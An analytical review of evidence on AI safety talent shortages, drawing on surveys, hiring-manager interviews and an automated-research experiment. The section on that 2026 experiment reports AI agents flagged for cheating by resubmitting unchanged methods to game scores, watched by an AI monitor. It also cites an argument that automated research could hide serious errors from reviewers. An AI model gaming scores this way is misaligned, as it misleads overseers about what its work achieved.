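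It is unclear how much of this applies to AI safety, because the skills question covered the whole movement and nobody has published separate results for AI safety organisations. On average, respondents thought 26.8 per cent of the movement's resources should go to work on AI over the next five years, which was similar to the 2019 average. Individual answers ranged from about 5 to 45 per cent. AI received the largest share of any single cause, but these leaders wanted nearly three-quarters of the resources to go elsewhere, so the recruits they most wanted may not be the ones AI safety groups are looking for.

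The respondents seem to have seen AI safety as partly a separate field. They agreed most strongly with a statement that AI safety work should include many more people who are not into effective altruism. They also favoured separate student groups for AI safety and effective altruism at top universities. They leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other effective altruist ideas, and agreement had fallen by more than one point on a seven-point scale since the 2023 Forum, although different people may have attended. If AI safety organisations recruit mainly outside effective altruism, the supply of people inside the movement is a poor guide to whom they can hire.

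### The 2025 survey of 38 leaders

80,000 Hours surveyed AI safety organisations directly in 2025. Benjamin Todd and his colleague Conor Barnes heard from 38 people and reported the answers in a newsletter that September. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* names four kinds of people whom employers seemed to have trouble finding:

- great chiefs of staff, who need a mix of skills that the newsletter sums up as organisation-building;
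- people with policy experience;
- Mandarin speakers;
- European citizens who know about AI.

The list is far more useful to a job-seeker than a rating of "talent constraint", and it gives the sort of detail 80,000 Hours had promised in 2018. It also shows how narrow a shortage can be. A new course might teach people AI policy, but to fill these gaps they would also need a European passport or Mandarin, which few adults could learn in time to apply for next year's jobs. It is quicker to teach AI safety to people who already have the passport or the language, and the newsletter encourages such readers to build up their knowledge.

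None of the four is a technical researcher. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because the newsletter gives no counts or full ranking, so technical researchers could have come fifth by a single vote or not come up at all. It also omits the wording of the questions, the number of people approached and the names of the organisations. The newsletter describes the respondents as "top figures in AI safety" and people running top organisations, but the title of its later republication, Conor Barnes (2025), *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, describes them as hiring managers. The difference matters because a founder and a hiring manager at the same organisation could easily disagree about what it lacks.

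The rest of the newsletter is the respondents' advice on becoming employable. They most often recommended BlueDot's training courses, followed by several fellowships, including MATS. They also urged applicants to publish their work, because employers need evidence that a person can do the job. Several said that one to three years of relevant experience plus a course or fellowship could be enough for posts outside technical research. Conor Barnes concluded from this that people don't need ten or more years of experience to contribute.

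That is more encouraging than MATS's finding later the same year that research employers were short of senior people. Both could be right, since the advice about short experience excludes technical research. But the newsletter went to people looking for work and ended by pointing them to more than 300 vacancies on 80,000 Hours' own job board. Its author therefore had good reason to select answers that readers could act on, rather than, say, a need for people with fifteen years' experience.

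### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* contains the clearest recent statement that AI safety lacks people rather than money. It reports on a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event run by CEA for people who work on risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The report gives the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication. First on its list of points on which attendees broadly agreed is "Talent, not funding, is currently the binding constraint on the AI safety field."

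The sentence comes from a part of the report that summarises common themes in memos attendees wrote and shared at the event, not from the survey. The published survey questions cover the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, the arrival of AGI, and which risks and sub-fields should receive more resources. They do not cover whether talent or funding is the greater constraint. Readers can easily mistake the claim for a survey result because the summary at the top of the report repeats it a few lines below the survey's averages, with no mention of memos.

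The report doesn't say how many memos there were, how many discussed talent, or whether any disagreed, so a reader can't tell how many of the attendees hold this view. People also choose what to write memos about, and someone who thinks the field is short of money has little reason to write one for an audience that appears to have settled the matter. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the report, though its human authors say that they checked every claim and found no errors. The claim may well be a fair summary of the memos, but the report does not reproduce them.

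The report doesn't specify what kind of talent is lacking. One commenter asked which talents were in short supply, and whether the shortage was only of people able to start and lead organisations. The question came from a respondent's remark that field-building aimed at such experienced people mattered much more than field-building for juniors. The respondent also considered most AI safety fellowships to be, in effect, internship programmes for the AI companies.

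The survey's results on sub-fields bear indirectly on staffing. Fifty-eight respondents chose, from a list of 14, up to three sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States formed the top group. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent, or about nine people. Most fellowships train researchers, but a field that followed these preferences would need more recruits who can deal with politicians, companies and the public.

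The low rank doesn't show that research groups have all the staff they want. The question was about where more resources should go, so someone who thinks technical research is the field's most important work but already gets the largest share could reasonably have chosen three other areas. "Resources" also covers both people and money, so respondents who wanted more advocacy may have meant more advocates, more money for existing advocates, or both.

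Some preferences also depended on how soon respondents expected AGI, which the survey defined as AI able to do over 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into the risk that AI with the wrong goals takes control, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards putting in fewer. People who agree that the field needs talent may therefore disagree about which kinds of people it needs.

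### Whose views the Summit represents

The best-supported objection to the report came from a commenter called Jan, who argued that the organisers had selected attendees partly for views common at Constellation and Trajan House, shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. Jan estimated that this group accounted for perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers then asked attendees to read memos by some of the group's most central members, polled the attendees, and presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. Jan's example was the risk of people using AI to seize power. Several widely read memos had promoted it as a priority, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it.

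One of the organisers replied that this lean was fair for an event about existential risk. He accepted that the memos had had an effect, but thought it was probably smaller than Jan had suggested. The organisers had recommended some memos at the start, but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and several of the recommended ones did worse than others. He also thought it likely that many people had completed the survey before reading the memos, though he didn't have full data.

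This reply reasonably defends the survey, but not the claim about talent. If that claim came from the memos, it doesn't matter when people filled in the survey. Ranking memos by votes would also have put the most popular opinions at the top, which makes a consensus look broader than it is.

A second commenter thought the organiser had missed Jan's point, since several other groups also care about existential risk. He listed MIRI, the campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five were decently represented. The second commenter was more worried that an event of this size averages the opinions of a few real thought leaders with those of many others. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, which announced an earlier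 edition for about 160 people, had already said that the event was not an attempt to gather those doing the most valuable work.

None of these commenters applied the objection to talent and funding, but it matters there too. In 2023 CEA's intended attendees for the event included grantmakers. Leaders who meet grantmakers at invitation-only events probably find it easier to raise money than leaders who don't, and are less likely to see funding as the field's main problem. A campaign group or a Chinese research group with no such contacts might well have written a different memo.

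### Comparison with the 2016–2019 ratings

The Summit claim agrees with the 2018 ratings, in which leaders scored talent constraint at 2.8 and funding constraint at 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, but it can't show whether the gap has since grown or shrunk. If the funding score had risen to 2.5 and the talent score had stayed the same, talent would still have been the tighter constraint, and attendees could have written the same memos. The two later polls can't show how the gap changed either, because the 2024 Forum survey didn't compare talent with funding and 80,000 Hours published nothing on funding in 2025.

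The kinds of people that leaders asked for are easier to compare. Policy expertise ranked high in all four polls, although the polls measured different things. In 2018, leaders often chose management and operations as needs of their own organisations, and government and policy expertise as a need of the movement. In 2024, leadership, management and policy scored near the top when respondents judged what was valuable. In 2025, employers had trouble finding chiefs of staff and people with policy experience. At the 2026 Summit, policy and governance was among the leading sub-fields that respondents thought deserved more resources.

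The four polls agree despite changes in wording, so together they are better evidence than any one of them. They are still weaker evidence than four independent polls would be, because 80,000 Hours or CEA was involved in every poll and drew respondents from overlapping groups.

Technical expertise, by contrast, seems to have become a lower priority. About half the respondents in 2018 thought the movement needed more machine-learning and AI expertise. Many technical skills scored relatively low in 2024, and technical research came tenth of 14 in 2026. Leaders may think the fellowships have since met much of the need. But most of the 2024 respondents ran community-building organisations, and those in 2026 were judging the whole field's priorities, not their own vacancies, so neither group was well placed to say how hard it is to hire a good researcher.

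## Interviews with research hiring managers on senior staff and mentorship

In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 senior figures who hire researchers, and in late 2025 it interviewed 23. These two studies are the main source for the claim that AI safety research lacks senior people who can supervise. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of material published by late April 2026, warns that it relies on MATS for every kind of post except grantmaking. MATS trains junior researchers and wants these employers to hire them, so it has unusually good access to the employers and a stake in what they say.

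### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The first study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* by yams, Jones and colleagues, appeared in May 2024. It began as a check on a common claim in the field that AI safety mainly lacks research leadership. The interviews lasted between 30 minutes and two hours, and MATS promised the interviewees anonymity. They included senior researchers and heads of organisations, as well as funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts, some of whom presumably had no research posts to fill.

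MATS sorted the people that employers described into three types. A *Connector* starts new research agendas by linking theories about the dangers of AI to experiments that researchers can run now. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris are two of the study's examples. An *Iterator* works within an existing agenda, running experiments quickly and using each result to choose the next one. Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez are examples. An *Amplifier* knows enough to be useful as a researcher but contributes most by managing people and projects or by communicating the work. The types overlap, especially among experienced people.

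| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Experienced Iterators | Amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments |
| Technical organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder, usually a Connector, already supplies the ideas |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | Founders can no longer manage everybody themselves |
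| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors | They prefer work on a few established directions to new agendas |

University researchers also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than the companies or small organisations did.

The claim about research leadership was partly true. It held mainly for mid-sized organisations, where the need for Amplifiers became strong at around 20 staff. Even there, employers often cared more about a candidate's ability to work with people than about original ideas. Several said that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, and that new hires could do without such vision because existing leaders had it. The smallest organisations seldom needed Amplifiers, and the study describes them as generally limited by funding. In early 2024, a small group could therefore have said it needed money while one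 three times its size said it needed managers.

In the discussion of the study by yams and colleagues, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, objected to the first row of the table, saying that the team considered managers its most important hire and expected a lack of management capacity to limit its growth. Someone who worked on the study replied that each manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a programme like MATS should still train several Iterators for every manager. Many interviewees had asked for about 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors.

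The reply makes sense for a training programme, which can use the numbers employers ask for to decide how many people of each type to train. But it doesn't identify what limits the team, because that depends on which type is missing at the moment. An employer that wants 50 Iterators and 10 managers, and has no managers to spare, can't use many of the Iterators yet.

MATS also judged how hard it was to find each type outside the field. Amplifiers were plentiful elsewhere, and organisations often successfully hired people with little background in AI safety for these roles, but too few were arriving to meet demand. An Iterator from outside might need six months or more of extra training. Hiring a Connector from outside was nearly impossible, because people learn to reason about AI safety mostly by practising it in conversation with experts, who have little time. Meanwhile, MATS and similar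 programmes received many applications from inexperienced people who hoped to become Connectors.

The low demand for Connectors may partly reflect the fact that MATS interviewed leaders of existing organisations. One reader compared asking these organisations how many Connectors they need with asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The study team replied that it had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organisations. If the field's biggest need were for research agendas that nobody had started, these interviews would be a poor way to discover it.

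### How a shortage of supervisors keeps juniors out

John Teichman of MATS carried out all 23 interviews for the second study and wrote the report. He spoke mostly to founders, hiring managers and leaders of teams or programmes. Their employers included AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. The interviews mostly covered technical research. The main finding is that many talented juniors want to enter the field, but the organisations can't absorb and develop them.

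An organisation can run out of mentorship capacity while it still has money to hire more junior staff. It then looks for people who need hardly any supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute immediately.

An employer in this position has little room for bad hires, because a weak recruit takes up supervision that a stronger one could have had. MATS found that employers relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. These counted for more than qualifications, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references helped little because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

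To get a job, a junior researcher needs a trusted researcher's recommendation and a record of working independently. But the usual way to get both is to work under a senior researcher, which requires a job. A fellowship can solve this problem for the people it admits. For everyone else it tends to persist, and so does the shortage of supervisors, since people who never get trained can't become supervisors themselves.

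Organisations can train too few juniors even when each employer acts sensibly. Training a junior uses senior staff's time now, and the junior may later take the skills to a competitor or an AI company. The whole field would gain from more training than any one organisation has reason to provide, which is the usual argument for donors funding fellowships.

MATS reports one exception, which is that some large, well-established organisations clearly had the capacity to grow but couldn't hire because of internal rules on headcount. Neither a donation nor a better supply of candidates would have helped them. The report doesn't name these organisations or give their number, so the exception could cover two teams or a large share of the field's jobs.

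The AI companies also have many posts for which a fellowship is poor preparation. Safety researchers there test new ideas, and other staff build the successful ones into products without making the products worse at anything else. Building them in requires senior software engineers, who come largely from the companies' existing staff, so more fellowship graduates would do little to relieve a shortage of these engineers.

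The interviewees suggested several ways to improve the evidence on candidates. One was for every fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering independence, speed, communication and *research taste*, the ability to pick promising questions and scope them sensibly. Some employers wanted to observe people for longer, because three months is often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people. Better evidence would help employers choose the right juniors, but it wouldn't increase how many their senior staff could supervise.

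Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, gave a similar account in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that MATS sponsors and whose host has donated to MATS. In the episode, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said hiring managers report having money and a clear need but finding few people who meet their standard. As a team grows, he said, the main question becomes whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and could soon manage others. He said some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and he believed one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18.

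### BlueDot's interviews

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. Their main difficulty was finding people who can lead work independently and who care deeply about AI risk. In BlueDot's composite profiles of such people, the research lead is a recognised expert who has taken studies from first question to publication, and the engineer can turn vague requirements into a working system. The policy lead has worked directly with government, and the communications lead has managed large projects and has a public record of good work.

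These employers did not require experience in AI safety, since few people have five years of it. They would accept an excellent record on similar projects elsewhere if the candidate could explain why the work mattered to them. This makes the pool of potential senior hires much larger than the field. BlueDot adds that the organisations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of big technology companies. This again raises Naik's question of why employers who are short of staff don't pay more.

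BlueDot's findings confirm only part of the MATS study, although *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* treats them as confirmation. Both groups of employers wanted people who could work alone. BlueDot doesn't report that a lack of supervision was the reason, and employers could prefer such people simply because they produce more. BlueDot also has an interest in one of its conclusions. Its article says the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context about AI risk, and recommends its own free 30-hour course as the way to get it.

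Job advertisements, a small independent check, support the claim that juniors have few openings, though they can't show why. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 open posts listed on the recruitment pages of eight organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6 per cent, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title. The count excludes the large AI companies and posts that organisations fill through their contacts.

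### An invented example of growth by training

In a hypothetical field, 100 senior researchers each train three juniors at a time, and training takes three years. Half the juniors then become senior researchers in the field, and the other half leave. After three years, 150 of the 300 juniors have become seniors, which raises the total from 100 to 250. This is equivalent to compound growth of about 36 per cent a year. Growth would be slower if any of the original seniors left.

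The number of juniors each senior trains has a large effect on growth, even if nothing else changes. With two each, the field would have 200 seniors after three years, growing by about 26 per cent a year. Doubling every year would bring the total to 800 over the same period, but each of the original seniors would have to train 14 juniors at once.

Real teams have been growing at least that fast. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, and that MATS and the nonprofit FAR AI were doubling. A team can grow faster than it trains seniors if it recruits experienced people from elsewhere, promotes juniors early or gives each manager more people. Some companies seem to have chosen the last option, given the managers with 10 to 20 reports. This may work well when the people are already competent, but a manager with 14 beginners would probably turn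 fewer than half of them into senior researchers.

The example also shows how much depends on numbers that nobody has published. The MATS report doesn't cover how many juniors a typical senior can supervise, how long a junior takes to become a supervisor or how many succeed.

### What these interviews can establish

MATS describes its 2025 report as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". Interviews are a good way to learn how employers explain their own decisions. The surveys of 2016 to 2019 asked leaders to rate talent and funding, which gave a manager no way to report that their company had frozen its headcount. A manager can say so in an interview, and anonymity helps because few people would publicly blame their employer's bureaucracy for an unfilled post.

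Because the interviewees are anonymous, readers can't tell how many of them work closely together or already serve as MATS mentors. One person did all the interviewing and analysis in 2025, so nobody can check whether a second analyst would have drawn the same conclusions. The report attributes one view to "a majority" of technical organisations but doesn't give the number.

A larger problem is that hiring managers may be wrong about their own organisations. A senior researcher who dislikes supervising, or whose employer rewards papers and not management, would probably also report having no time to train juniors. It is hard to tell from interviews whether senior staff can't supervise more people or have decided not to. Records of how they spend their time would help, as would following organisations that gain a supervisor to see whether they take on more juniors.

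MATS's own interest affects the two studies in different ways. The finding that employers depend on references from trusted researchers and on long observation closely matches what MATS offers, and the 2025 report ends by asking for donations. But the report also includes the criticism that three-month fellowships are often too short, and the prediction that demand for junior researchers who mainly run experiments will fall. MATS also uses the studies to decide whom to admit. In 2024 it favoured Iterators because of what employers had said, and a flattering but false answer would have left it with fellows nobody wanted to hire.

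The interviews are good evidence that limited supervision stops at least some organisations from hiring juniors they could afford. They can't show that this holds the field back more than low salaries, weak selection or a shortage of money at small organisations.

### How the answers changed between 2024 and 2025

Technical employers still wanted Iterators in late 2025, but their standards had apparently risen. The 2024 report said that even inexperienced Iterators could contribute a great deal to a team with many experiments to run. By the 2025 report, employers wanted people who needed minimal supervision. In 2024, MATS had considered it only partly true that research leadership was in short supply, but by 2025 the shortage had become a major bottleneck. Some of these differences could come from the choice of interviewees, as the studies did not follow the same organisations over time,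 or from a change of interviewer.

Forecasts of future needs also changed. The interviewees' predictions conflicted in 2024, but in 2025 most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the routine experimental work. Organisations also expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical tasks, but they still saw a growing need for Amplifiers, especially in governance.

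The forecast rests partly on what companies had already seen with programming. Some teams said AI had completely changed how they worked in three years. Senior engineers got much more out of it than juniors did, because they could recognise badly designed code and correct it. Juniors often accepted whatever the AI produced, and somebody had to rewrite it later. Automation was therefore raising the standard employers expected of people.

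A reader of the 2025 report asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 findings held up. The reader found the new report convincing but worried about what would happen if the predicted jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers never appeared. MATS replied that it had not expressly assessed the earlier report, but its impression was that the three types still made sense and the emphasis was shifting. MATS said AI companies still wanted Iterators, while admitting that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years. The companies were also looking for people who combined the two research types or at least had exceptional research taste. MATS called the predictions "directionally correct, but subject to change" and proposed looking again in two years.

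That answer gives little guidance to someone choosing what to learn, and Kidd's own forecast makes the choice harder. He gave the 2025 study direction and editorial support, but in his January 2026 interview he expected Amplifiers to be the type most in demand in a year or two. He also said that hardly anyone hires Connectors, because the good ones are already well known and often lead their own organisations. His forecast and the study's are compatible if Connectors become more valuable without becoming more employable. A new Connector might do a great deal of good by starting an organisation but still find no suitable vacancy, which is roughly what the reader feared.

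Not every employer thinks in these categories. When Google DeepMind's AGI safety team advertised several jobs, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that they were not looking for any single type of person.

### Testing the forecast against automated research in 2026

The forecast assumes that AI will take over running experiments while people continue to decide what to try. An August 2026 experiment tested both parts of that assumption on one kind of problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built teams of AI agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small language models. Two of the three researchers have Anthropic affiliations, so the company has an interest in the result.

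Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score on several public tests. They could see each other's results and try again. The best methods reduced the bad behaviour on all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour in AI model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

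Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the target behaviour and preserved the model's general abilities. Researchers might have done much better if they could have tested and revised their ideas.

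In a second comparison, which matters more for the forecast, thirty new runs each started from a researcher's idea, and in thirty others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores, so on these problems the agents needed neither an experienced person's advice on what to try nor an Iterator to run the experiments. Both groups had read the same published research, so the result does not mean that human ideas in general were useless.

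This supports the prediction that routine experimental work will lose value, but gives only limited support to the idea that Connectors will become more valuable. The researchers in the experiment proposed ways to solve a problem that someone else had already defined and made measurable. A Connector's most distinctive work is the earlier step of noticing a danger and finding a way to study it, and people still did that in the experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, AI searches for promising methods and people refine them. Choosing among methods once the problem is clear seems to be the skill that loses the most value. It overlaps with research taste, which the employers in the 2025 study had expected to become more important.

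Many important problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, have no clear test for a correct answer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that because people find it hard to judge answers to such vague tasks, automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice. This could happen even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone, and developers could then wrongly conclude that their next system was safe. If this is right, automation makes people who can spot subtle mistakes more valuable, and those are mostly the senior researchers already in short supply.

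Even on the measurable problems, the results needed checking. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Another AI system did the monitoring, so the experiment doesn't show how much senior staff time such checks would take at an ordinary organisation.

The pace of change is also uncertain. The researcher David Demitri Africa (2026) forecast that, if AI progress is moderate, AI could fully automate open-ended experimental work by mid-2027, but not a whole research project. In his fast scenario, researchers would by then be managing mostly or entirely AI systems.

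Automation could relieve the shortage of supervisors now and make it worse later. A senior researcher who hands experiments to AI agents needs fewer juniors to get the same work done, but then fewer juniors are learning to become seniors. If each senior in the invented field trained one junior instead of three, there would be 150 seniors after three years rather than 250. To prevent this, a fellowship would have to pay for training that employers no longer needed for their current projects.

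### Policy organisations

Almost none of this evidence is about policy work. MATS left policy organisations out of its 2024 analysis because it doubted it had enough data, and it warns that its 2025 findings on governance come from only a few interviews.

Those interviewees said that the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, what regulators can do or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Candidates also needed to be able to explain technical matters to non-experts, work with people who disagreed with them and accept partial victories. They could learn only some of this by reading. The interviewees wanted programmes to place people in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which they considered far more useful than policy projects done in isolation. So juniors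 in policy also need supervised experience, but officials and legislators' staff can provide some of it. A shortage of senior people inside AI safety organisations may therefore matter less for them.

*Some talent needs in AI governance* (Clarke, June 2023) is the most detailed public account of these organisations' needs. Clarke interviewed a small number of people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. In *Aptitudes for AI governance work*, he says that these conversations totalled about five hours and that he had worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the employers he covered, on the supply of people for the field.

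Every organisation wanted people for what Clarke calls policy development, or working out concrete proposals for what a government or AI company should do. Demand was high because opportunities to get policies adopted had become more frequent. Few people could do the work, since it requires judging whether a policy would do more good than harm and knowing in detail how an official would put it into practice. The Centre particularly wanted researchers who could develop an agenda and work with little supervision. Think tanks and AI companies also needed people who could build agreement among the people who would have to carry out a policy. At Rethink Priorities, the lack of a research manager had held back growth until shortly before the interviews.

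Clarke found a shortage of technical researchers who could handle questions that were not yet clearly defined, such as how good decentralised AI training will become. Employers told him that junior researchers often knew too few concrete facts about law, institutions and technology, and spent too much effort learning who was working on what in the field. Weak writing held some of them back, though he thought writing was easier to improve than reasoning.

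These needs resemble what research employers told MATS two years later, especially the preference for people who can work independently. But five hours of interviews from 2023 can't show what policy organisations lack in 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found "close to zero" public information about policy organisations' current hiring needs. It mentions unpublished evidence, which readers can't check, that they want experienced political operators and people who understand both technology and policy.

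The same review notes that many policy jobs are tied to a place. Work on American policy usually means living in or near Washington, and work on European Union policy means being in Brussels. Some government posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. A reader of Clarke's post had asked how far his findings applied outside the countries he had in mind, since someone highly qualified for policy work in Britain might be badly underqualified in the United States. Two organisations could both report a shortage of policy staff but have almost no candidates in common, so a programme that trained people for Washington would do little for an employer in Brussels.

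## Interviews and first-hand accounts on operations, management and founders

In March 2018, 80,000 Hours argued that effective altruism had too few people who could recruit and pay researchers and policy staff and organise their work. Its article, *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* (Todd and Duda, 2018), placed operations among the roles that would do the most good in the movement and in work on existential risk. A lightly updated version, *Operations management*, remains online. Much of its evidence came from AI safety, since eight of the 12 people consulted had worked at MIRI, FHI or CSER.

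The survey evidence was weaker than the 2018 article's title suggests. In the 2017 survey, 10 leaders said their own organisation needed operations staff, compared with 15 for management and 20 for generalist researchers. The operations figure doubled to 20 in the 2018 survey. The need may have grown that fast, but the article may also have influenced respondents, who could have read it by then.

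The survey had not asked separately about the value of operations staff, so 80,000 Hours asked two managers who hired them. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI said a typical project manager there raised about $1 million a year in grants. Kyle Scott of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million. These figures have the same problems as the survey's valuations and come from only two people.

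According to the article, organisations didn't simply recruit from ordinary businesses because operations staff constantly make small decisions that depend on what the organisation values, such as how much legal risk to take over a visa. Newcomers also had to work with colleagues who talked in rough numerical estimates and gave blunt feedback, and those who cared less about effective altruism were much more likely to leave. Outsiders did better where the work followed clear steps or the organisation was large and established. Some of the people consulted placed less weight on commitment to the movement than 80,000 Hours did.

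Low pay was another reason. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER said universities fixed the salaries of their project managers, while businesses paid more for the same skills. 80,000 Hours agreed that organisations should pay operations staff more.

By 2020 the shortage of operations staff had apparently eased. 80,000 Hours added a note saying that several hiring rounds had succeeded, outsiders had become easier to recruit and competition for vacancies had increased. Around the start of 2022, people who hired operations staff disagreed about whether the shortage had returned. One, who recruited for Open Philanthropy, could easily think of more than ten organisations struggling to fill these roles. Another, who had hired for fully remote organisations, had never noticed a shortage, and their hiring rounds now produced about ten highly skilled candidates, up from two or three in 2018. This employer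 suspected that the struggling organisations were mostly those that required staff to live in expensive cities, but accepted that executives and founders might still be scarce.

### How an empty operations post stops research hiring

Recruitment needs both hard operations (writing the contract and obtaining the visa) and soft operations (defining the job, designing a test for it and judging the results). A head of operations usually oversees both. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Tanya Singh for its podcast in 2018, said her operations work at FHI allowed the institute to hire and grow much faster.

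A hypothetical research group without such a person has eight employees and a director who can spare 20 hours a week to run it. Each employee creates two hours a week of payroll, expenses and office problems, which leaves the director four hours a week for recruitment. Hiring a researcher takes 100 hours, so the first hire takes 25 weeks. With nine employees, the director has two hours a week left for recruitment, and the next hire takes 50 weeks. With ten, the director has no time left and hiring stops, even if the group has plenty of money and excellent applicants.

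If the group had instead hired a head of operations at the beginning, it would have nine employees, who create 18 hours of routine work a week. A head of operations working 40 hours would have 22 left for recruitment, enough to hire the next researcher in under five weeks, and the director would get back 20 hours a week to supervise people. But finding a head of operations takes 100 hours too. A director who waits until the group has ten employees can no longer make that hire without neglecting something else.

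The director could buy some of this help. An accountant can run the payroll, and a *fiscal sponsor*, an established organisation that takes legal and financial responsibility for a new project, can handle much of the hard operations. The decision about whom to hire is harder to hand over. In interviews in 2026, leaders of young organisations described doing both research and operations themselves and putting off outside hires. These accounts fit the example, but they don't show how many research hires anyone lost or delayed as a result.

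### The claim that generalists are scarcer than researchers

In spring 2026, Topaz and colleagues made a stronger version of the 2018 argument, this time about AI safety alone. Their post, *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* (2026), called generalists, including founders, the field's binding constraint. They claimed that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that a generalist does more good. They based this on their own hiring, two years of running training programmes and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. The post also advertised the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists that the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation were about to start.

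Topaz and colleagues counted more than 20 research fellowships, which they expected to take 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. They also counted about seven fellowships for other work, which they expected to take around 300. They argued that young generalists have no path comparable to the one for researchers, and typically run a university group and then hope for a job offer. They estimated that field-building organisations hired only five to ten generalists a year through the existing programmes.

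The difference in the number of places doesn't establish a shortage, because it roughly matches the make-up of the field. On these figures, 11 to 13 per cent of fellows were training for something other than research, and Topaz and colleagues estimated that the field had a few hundred people doing such work and a few thousand researchers. Their case therefore depends on whether generalist jobs are harder to fill. They reported that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants but at most five qualified ones.

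At about the same time, two experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field published an interview study of how AI safety organisations hire generalists. They approached about 20 organisations and counted eight interviews: seven conversations, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. Most participants worked in field-building or governance, so the study provides little evidence about technical research groups.

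The participants disagreed about whether there was a general shortage. One, who matched candidates with employers, said about half the jobs they filled in a year were close to operations. The leader of a small research organisation said hiring operations staff was not among its main problems, because it had filled its latest vacancy through a personal recommendation. An organisation with good contacts may not notice a shortage until somebody leaves and nobody it knows is available. The interviewers acknowledged that their own situation made them likely to see a shortage.

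### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

The same two people later conducted 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven with leaders and recruiters in the field. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post managing special projects. Several interviewees struggled to understand how posts could attract so many applicants and still stay empty for months.

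Both can happen if employers want several qualities that are rarely found in the same person. Topaz and colleagues list three: commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety and general competence. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of 500 applicants meet each requirement, independently of the others. Only four will meet all three. If the employer is willing to teach the successful candidate about AI safety, the number rises to 20, which could make the vacancy much easier to fill without any more applicants.

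Applications have also become less informative. Employers said AI tools had made it easy to apply for many jobs and to produce a CV that matched an advertisement suspiciously well. One recruiter had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs. Some employers still had plenty of choice, and one routinely found at least 20 people in a hiring round who looked ready for the next stage. At another organisation, however, candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, and someone with a less obvious background did very well.

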